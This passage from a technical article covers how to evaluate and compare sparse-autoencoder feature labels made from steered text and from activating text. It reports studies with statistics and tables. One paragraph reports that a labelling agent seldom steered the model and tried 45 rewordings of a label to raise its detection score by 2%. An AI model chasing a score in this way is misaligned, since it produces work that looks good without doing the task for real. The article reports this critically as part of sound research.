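Distractors from random features make the test easy to pass. If the other two sets consist of Python code and Bible verses, a judge can match feature 20,518's texts to the label "complaints about faulty goods", but also to broader labels such as "shopping", "bad moods" or "everyday life". A pass shows that the label fits this feature's texts better than it fits two arbitrary alternatives, but the label could still be too broad to use.

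Similar features make better distractors. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They propose this for testing activation-based labels, and cite work showing that many such labels don't distinguish between similar features. The method also suits steered text. For example, if the nearest neighbours of feature 20,518 promote praise for new purchases and complaints about bad service, only a label that mentions both complaints and goods will reliably identify the right set.

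Reversing the task also exposes vague labels. The judge receives one set of steered texts and the labels of 20 features, and chooses one label for the texts. It should seldom choose "Everyday life" when more specific labels are available. The experimenter can also count how often the judge chooses that label for other features' texts, to measure how uninformative it is.

The judge's instructions can favour one kind of label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told the judge to look for the literal words or the themes of the label, and warned that noisy texts may still contain its keywords. This helps labels that came from lists of promoted tokens, because the same tokens appear in the steered text. It gives little help to a label such as "steps out of the role and comments on it", whose words may never appear. For labels about tone or structure, the judge should be asked whether the texts have the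 described property, and the texts should be longer than 25 tokens.

Broken text can also make the test too easy. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature with a label about purchasing at one of the higher strengths they tried, the model wrote "purchase" again and again, which any judge could match to the label.

A judge from another company reduces the risk that explainer and judge share a bias, but doesn't remove it, since language models learn from much the same text. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a model describing a feature for a concept in one language may name the language only if it isn't English. A judge from another company could have the same bias and accept "cooking" as the label for a feature that promotes only English recipes. Including texts in other languages among the distractors would reveal the omission.

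### Repeating the test for one feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their test as fairly noisy, so they average over thousands of features. That works for comparing methods, but someone deciding whether to keep one label can't average over features, and a useless label passes a single round a third of the time.

Several rounds with different texts solve this. For a useless label, the chance of passing at least five rounds out of six is

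$$\frac{\binom{6}{5}\cdot 2+\binom{6}{6}}{3^6}=\frac{13}{729}\approx 1.8\%.$$

If a label must pass at least five of six rounds, a good label that passes each round 90% of the time will succeed about 89% of the time. About 18 of 1,000 useless labels would also pass. Requiring all six rounds cuts that to one or two, but the good label then succeeds only 53% of the time.

For feature 20,518, each round could use four new prompts, with one 100-token text per prompt. The six rounds would then need 24 texts, or 2,400 tokens. In each round, the judge sees the four texts next to texts from one similar feature and one random feature, generated from the same prompts at the same KL divergence. These distractors change each round. Each round also needs new target texts, because a judge that misreads a text once will probably misread it again.

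If the label fails on new prompts, generating more text from the prompts that the explainer saw can help to show why. If the label fails on that text too, the explainer probably misread the original texts. If it passes, the explainer may have included something in the label that came from the prompts, or the feature may have its effect only in certain settings. The scores for each prompt usually show which. If the effect depends on the setting, the label should specify the setting.

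## Comparing the label with one made from activating text

Once a steered-text label has passed its test, the experimenter can compare it with the one made from activating text to see whether either can replace the other. The comparison sometimes also reveals a mistake in one of them. The explainer should write each label without seeing the evidence for the other, because otherwise their agreement means little.

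### Measuring agreement

The quickest measure uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If **a** is the vector for the activation-based label and **s** the vector for the steered-text label, their agreement is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{s})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}.$$

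A similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself because labels tend to share stock phrases such as "concepts related to", which make any two of them look alike. A rank is easier to interpret. The experimenter compares the activation-based label with the steered-text labels of 1,000 features, including the label for the same feature. If that label ranks 40th, it is closer than 96% of the others. It also helps to measure how similar two activation-based labels are when the explainer writes them for the same feature from different passages, since a steered-text label is unlikely to come closer than that.

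Embeddings measure whether two labels are about similar things, which is not quite the same as agreement. "Complaints about faulty goods" is probably close to "praise for new purchases", but features that promote these two kinds of text would have nearly opposite effects. The two labels for feature 20,518 would get a middling score even though both are right.

A judge can do better by sorting each pair of labels into categories, such as "same concept", "one is broader", "different but connected" and "unrelated". The third category is unreliable because a language model can find a connection between almost any two labels. The experimenter should measure this by mixing in pairs whose labels come from different features and counting how many the judge calls "different but connected".

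The most informative comparison tests each label on the kind of data the other was made from. The matching test from the previous section shows whether an activation-based label can pick out the feature's steered text. For the other direction, Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a label predicts which text activates the feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A program finds the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with margins of about 1 to 3 points.

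| SAE features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange | One label written from all the evidence | The three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |

Labels written from promoted tokens predicted the activating text much worse than activation-based labels did. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2's residual stream, where a label written from both token lists came within 3.5 points of the activation-based one. None of these output-side labels was written from generated text.

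Passing this test is weak evidence that a particular label is correct. One "but" among five invented complaints about kettles could be enough for "complaints about faulty goods" to pass for feature 20,518, even though complaints don't activate it. A fail can also be misleading, because a label fails when the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences and the two averages tie. This is probably how some scores fell to 6%. Comparing the sizes of the two averages over more than ten sentences would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

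### One hundred Gemma features compared by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels by hand. They randomly sampled 100 features from SAEs with about 16,000 features each, half trained on Gemma-2 2B's residual stream and half on its MLP layers. They compared each feature's activation-based label with its VocabProj label and sorted the pairs into four groups.

- **Similar, 41%.** The promoted tokens are much the same as the activating ones, so the labels match. In the example, from layer 3, the VocabProj label is about genres of storytelling such as horror and suspense.
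- **Composition, 23%.** The labels describe different aspects of the feature and make more sense together, as with the "trade war" feature. Another example has "references to political events and milestones" on the input side and units of time, such as days, weeks and months, on the output side.
- **Abstraction, 23%.** The promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the activating text does. In the example, the broader concept is birdwatching and the study of birds.
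- **Different, 13%.** The labels have no clear relation. One feature activates on notable places, organisations and events, but its VocabProj label is about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation.

The output side is a list of tokens from the decoder direction, not steered text. The researchers left out TokenChange because its labels were often similar to VocabProj's. They also counted only labels that passed both the input test and the output test. This removes most of the plainly wrong labels, but it probably also removes many features whose two sides have little in common, so 13% is likely too low for features in general. The sample is also small, with 95% intervals of about 32% to 51% for the similar pairs and 8% to 21% for the different ones.

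Some of the 41% may be agreement about input rather than output. The projection of an early-layer feature often resembles the tokens that activate it, as the section on costs described. The storytelling example comes from layer 3 of a 26-layer model, so the match may only show that both methods found the same input. Steered text would show whether amplifying the feature produces horror stories.

The boundary between composition and "different" is also unclear. If a reader finds a connection in half of all unrelated pairs, the 13 pairs labelled "different" would be only half of the unrelated ones, and another 13 would be among the 23 compositions. Some pairs labelled "different" could also be compositions. In the "different" example, the feature's TokenChange label mentions the term "general", which suggests a simpler reading than self-reflection. A feature that is active on the names of organisations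 and promotes "General" might be helping to complete names such as "General Electric". This is a guess, but a few steered texts would test it.

### Steering an image encoder

The closest thing to a large comparison between steering labels and activation-based labels comes from images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors and a language model reads them. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using the ImageNet collection of photographs. To label a feature, they did the following:

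1. They gave the encoder a plain white image.
2. They added the feature's decoder direction, times a fixed strength, at every position in one layer of the encoder. They had chosen the strength on 500 validation features.
3. They asked the language model to describe the "highlighted element" in the image in one sentence.

For comparison, the same language model labelled each feature from the five images that activated it most. These images had either their inactive regions masked out or a heatmap over the active ones. A hybrid method gave the model the top images while steering the encoder with the feature.

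Four scores measure how well a label fits its feature. The first is the overlap between the image region where the feature is active and the region that a segmentation model selects from the label. The second, AUROC, is the chance that an image generated from the label by a diffusion model activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The third, the synthetic activation score, is the feature's average activation on those generated images. The fourth is the similarity between the label and the active parts of the top images, as measured by CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

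| Source of the label | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Steering and masked top images | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Steering and top images with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

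Steering labels did as well as labels from top images on overlap but had lower AUROC. The AUROC gap was wider in InternVL3, where steering labels scored 0.655 and labels from top images scored about 0.77. In a later layer of Gemma's encoder, steering alone had the best overlap of any method. The hybrid method had the highest AUROC and synthetic activation throughout.

All four scores measure what activates the feature, so the test favours labels made from the images that activate it most. Labels made by steering still scored respectably. The experiment doesn't test which label better describes the feature's effect on what the language model writes.

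Ferrando and colleagues checked that the steering labels depended on the feature by repeating the procedure on 1,000 features with random vectors of the same length, and with the directions shuffled between features. AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 with random vectors and 0.448 with shuffled directions, where 0.5 is chance. Synthetic activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008 in both cases. Masked top images reached an AUROC of 0.740 on the same features, so steering's improvement over random vectors was about 84% of theirs. The CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179 with random vectors, so small differences in CLIP score mean little.

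### Agreement as a filter, and a bias in the top images

Ferrando and colleagues then embedded both labels for each feature and compared the quality of the top-image labels at different levels of similarity. Top-image labels that were more similar to the steering label scored better, in both models and on every measure except Gemma's CLIP score. An experimenter could use low similarity to pick out the labels that most need checking. But agreement doesn't necessarily make a given feature's label more likely to be right. Some features stand for a simple, common concept that any method would label well, and these would produce the same pattern.

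The researchers looked at the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. Steering labels often described a background, while top-image labels named an animal in front of it. In one case the top-image label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering label described thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. With heatmaps, 125 of the 300 features (41.7%, although the paper prints 47.7% for Gemma) had a background label from steering and an animal label from the top images.

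The researchers chose these 125 features, under 2% of the SAE's total, for their large gaps, so the 41.7% doesn't measure how common the error is. Masking all but the active regions also prevented most of the errors without steering, reducing the count to 23 in Gemma and 19 in InternVL3. Adding steering to the heatmaps barely helped, leaving 116 and 117 errors.

The same bias could easily affect text. If most passages that activate a feature are product reviews, the explainer may put "product reviews" in the label even if the feature responds only to "but". Marking the active tokens corresponds to using a heatmap and leaves the rest of the passage visible. Hiding the rest would correspond to masking, but many language-model features depend on context, so the explainer would also lose real evidence. Steered text from neutral prompts is a useful check because it contains product reviews only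 if the feature or the model introduces them.

An unsteered baseline matters here as much as it does for text. When shown the white image without steering, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 described a blank white space. The 27-billion version, which wrote the labels in the main experiment, described a stylised bird in flight, even though larger explainers gave better steering labels overall.

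The scores probably don't apply to language-model features. An image encoder represents the picture, so the concept that activates a feature should usually be the same as the one the language model derives from it, but a feature in the middle of a language model may respond to one concept and help predict another. Prompting a model to describe its visual input is also closer to the self-explanation method of Kharlapenko and colleagues than to reading the text a steered model generates.

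### Activation-based labels that miss the output

In a project for the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often activation-based labels fail. They took the first 50 features of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and had Delphi, an open-source labelling library from EleutherAI, label each one. They compared these labels with human ones on five criteria, including whether the label covers most of the feature's activations and whether it mentions any clear effect on the output.

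They judged that 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and three were unclear or too long. One of these three used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, where a person wrote "temporal information in formal event announcements". Two were factually wrong, including one that described short substrings when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". The remaining seven described an input pattern when the feature was better described by its effect on the next token.

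Seven out of 50 is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%. The figure comes from one late layer, where features that act mainly on the output are more common, as the input and output scores showed. It also depends on the researchers' own judgement of which description is better.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix these failures. It could test hypotheses on new sentences, look up promoted tokens, and steer the model at a strength set by KL divergence. But it seldom steered, because it was trying to raise its fuzzing and detection scores, and evidence about the model's output doesn't help with either. Detection is the same kind of test as fuzzing, applied to whole sentences. On one feature, the agent tried 45 rewordings of its label to gain 2%, without investigating further.

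The researchers then asked interpretability experts to label features by hand, using their own prompts and steering. Only 27 features have scores for all three kinds of label.

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 features |

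Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low scores of human-written labels as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how good a label can be. But the scoring seems to be at least part of the problem. For feature 11, an expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. For another feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. A human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%, perhaps because the longer rule was harder for the judge to apply.

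The human labels may still be worse than their writers believe, since the same team set the criteria and decided that the labels met them. But a detection score can't show whether a label for the input is better than a label for the output. The slight negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between input-based and output-based scores also suggests this. An agent that writes labels from steered text needs a score measured on steered text, or it will gradually shift to labelling the input.

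### Reading a disagreement

The two labels can disagree because one of them is wrong, the steering strength was unsuitable, the feature has several meanings, or the feature responds to one thing and promotes another. It makes sense to check the first three explanations before accepting the last, because the last is the most interesting and therefore tempting to accept too early.

**A wrong label** should fail on new data of the kind it was made from, so the experimenter tests the activation-based label on new sentences and the steered-text label on new steered text. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. If the steered text had been about films, comparing it with Neuronpedia's label might have suggested that the feature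 had two roles, when in fact the label was wrong.

**An unsuitable strength** shows up as a steered-text label that changes with the clamp value. The activating passages show the feature at the values it normally reaches, so the fairest comparison uses text steered at a similar value, if the effect is visible there. If the labels agree at that value and differ only at higher ones, as with the self-disclaimer feature, the steered-text label should include the strength at which it holds. The labels can also differ because there are too few activating passages. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen leave open whether a much larger collection of activating text would have shown the second style that they found by steering, so this check includes reading more passages.

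A feature with **several meanings** can get two correct labels that each cover only part of it. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The experimenter can sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths, group them by topic, and label each group. If the steered-text label matches one of the smaller groups, the first activation-based label was incomplete. The experimenter should also label the steered texts separately for each kind of prompt. Using the openings of passages from each group as steering prompts can also help, because Hoang and colleagues found that removing one feature can shift different tokens in different contexts.

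Amplifying a feature can also affect topics that are absent from its activating text. In their 2024 sweep, Anthropic's researchers moved a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5, and the share of anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6 percentage points. A feature labelled for immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. The first feature did not appear to activate on text about immigration. It might have a broader meaning, such as conservative politics, or the model might associate the two positions. Steered text on neutral prompts could help distinguish these explanations, because a broader feature should also produce other conservative themes.

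**Different roles on the two sides** is the remaining explanation when each label passes on its own side, at a natural strength, and for most of the feature's range. The experimenter can test this explanation. If feature 20,518 turns a review towards complaint, complaints should follow more often in reviews where it activates on "but" than in similar reviews where it does not activate. Setting the feature to zero at those points should also make complaints less likely. A drop would be good evidence for the link, but the absence of a drop would be only weak evidence against it, because other features often carry the same information.

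This last step matters because steering on a neutral prompt activates the feature where it would normally be inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that a controlled effect supports a claim about the intervention, but explaining what the model does without intervention takes further evidence. It recommends, among other controls, replacing a feature's activation with values that occur naturally.

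Some pairs of labels will pass every check and still have no visible connection. It is more accurate to record both labels and the word "unexplained" than to invent a connection that others would find hard to test.

### One label or two

A single label is easier to read, search and remember than two. When a feature's two labels agree, the second adds nothing, so a catalogue can print one and record that both kinds of text support it. If the hand comparison is a guide, this may apply to around four in ten features.

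For the remaining features, two labels are better because each is tested differently. In the survey's terms, a description of the input has to predict activations on new text, including text where the feature should not activate, while a claim about the feature's role has to predict the effect of an intervention. If someone merges the labels into one phrase and a test goes badly, they can't tell which part failed.

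The results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues support describing the two sides separately. They had a language model summarise the labels from different methods into one description, and these summaries performed worse on both tests than the other combinations they tried. Joining the labels without saying which side each described worked well for matching steered text. But on the input test, joined labels scored below the activation-based label alone in all three rows of the table above, by 17 points for Llama. Part of the joined label described output, and sentences written to fit that part often failed to activate the feature.

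The label written from all the evidence did better than the activation-based label in every row. The explainer wrote it under instructions to state both what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered, and to relate the two only if they were related. The result is in effect two labels in one sentence. This suggests having the explainer first write the two labels separately, so that they can be compared, and then revise them using all the evidence, after which the revised labels need new tests.

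Danilov and colleagues name each feature for what steering does and report separately how active it is when the model speaks as the Assistant, plays a role or writes a story. In the early layer, the features that bring out the Assistant are about as active in stories (27% of their mean activation) as in the Assistant's own replies (26%). In the late layer, the figures are 0% and 47%. These results cover only eight features in the early layer and two in the late one. Still, a catalogue based only on activations could have missed the early features, and one based only on steering would have suggested that they are active mainly when the Assistant speaks.

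An entry for feature 20,518 could read:

> The feature is active on "but", "however" and similar words in product reviews. Amplifying it on neutral prompts, at clamp values of 20 to 27.5, promotes complaints about faulty goods. Complaints often follow these words in reviews, which may explain the link, but this has not yet been tested by removing the feature.

Most features in a large SAE will never have a steered-text label, because of the cost. Their entries should show the activation-based label under "Active on" and leave the second field empty, so that nobody mistakes that label for a prediction about steering. Where there is room for only one label, such as in a list of search results, readers who want to detect a topic in a model's activity need the activation-based label, and readers who want to change what the model writes need the steered-text label.
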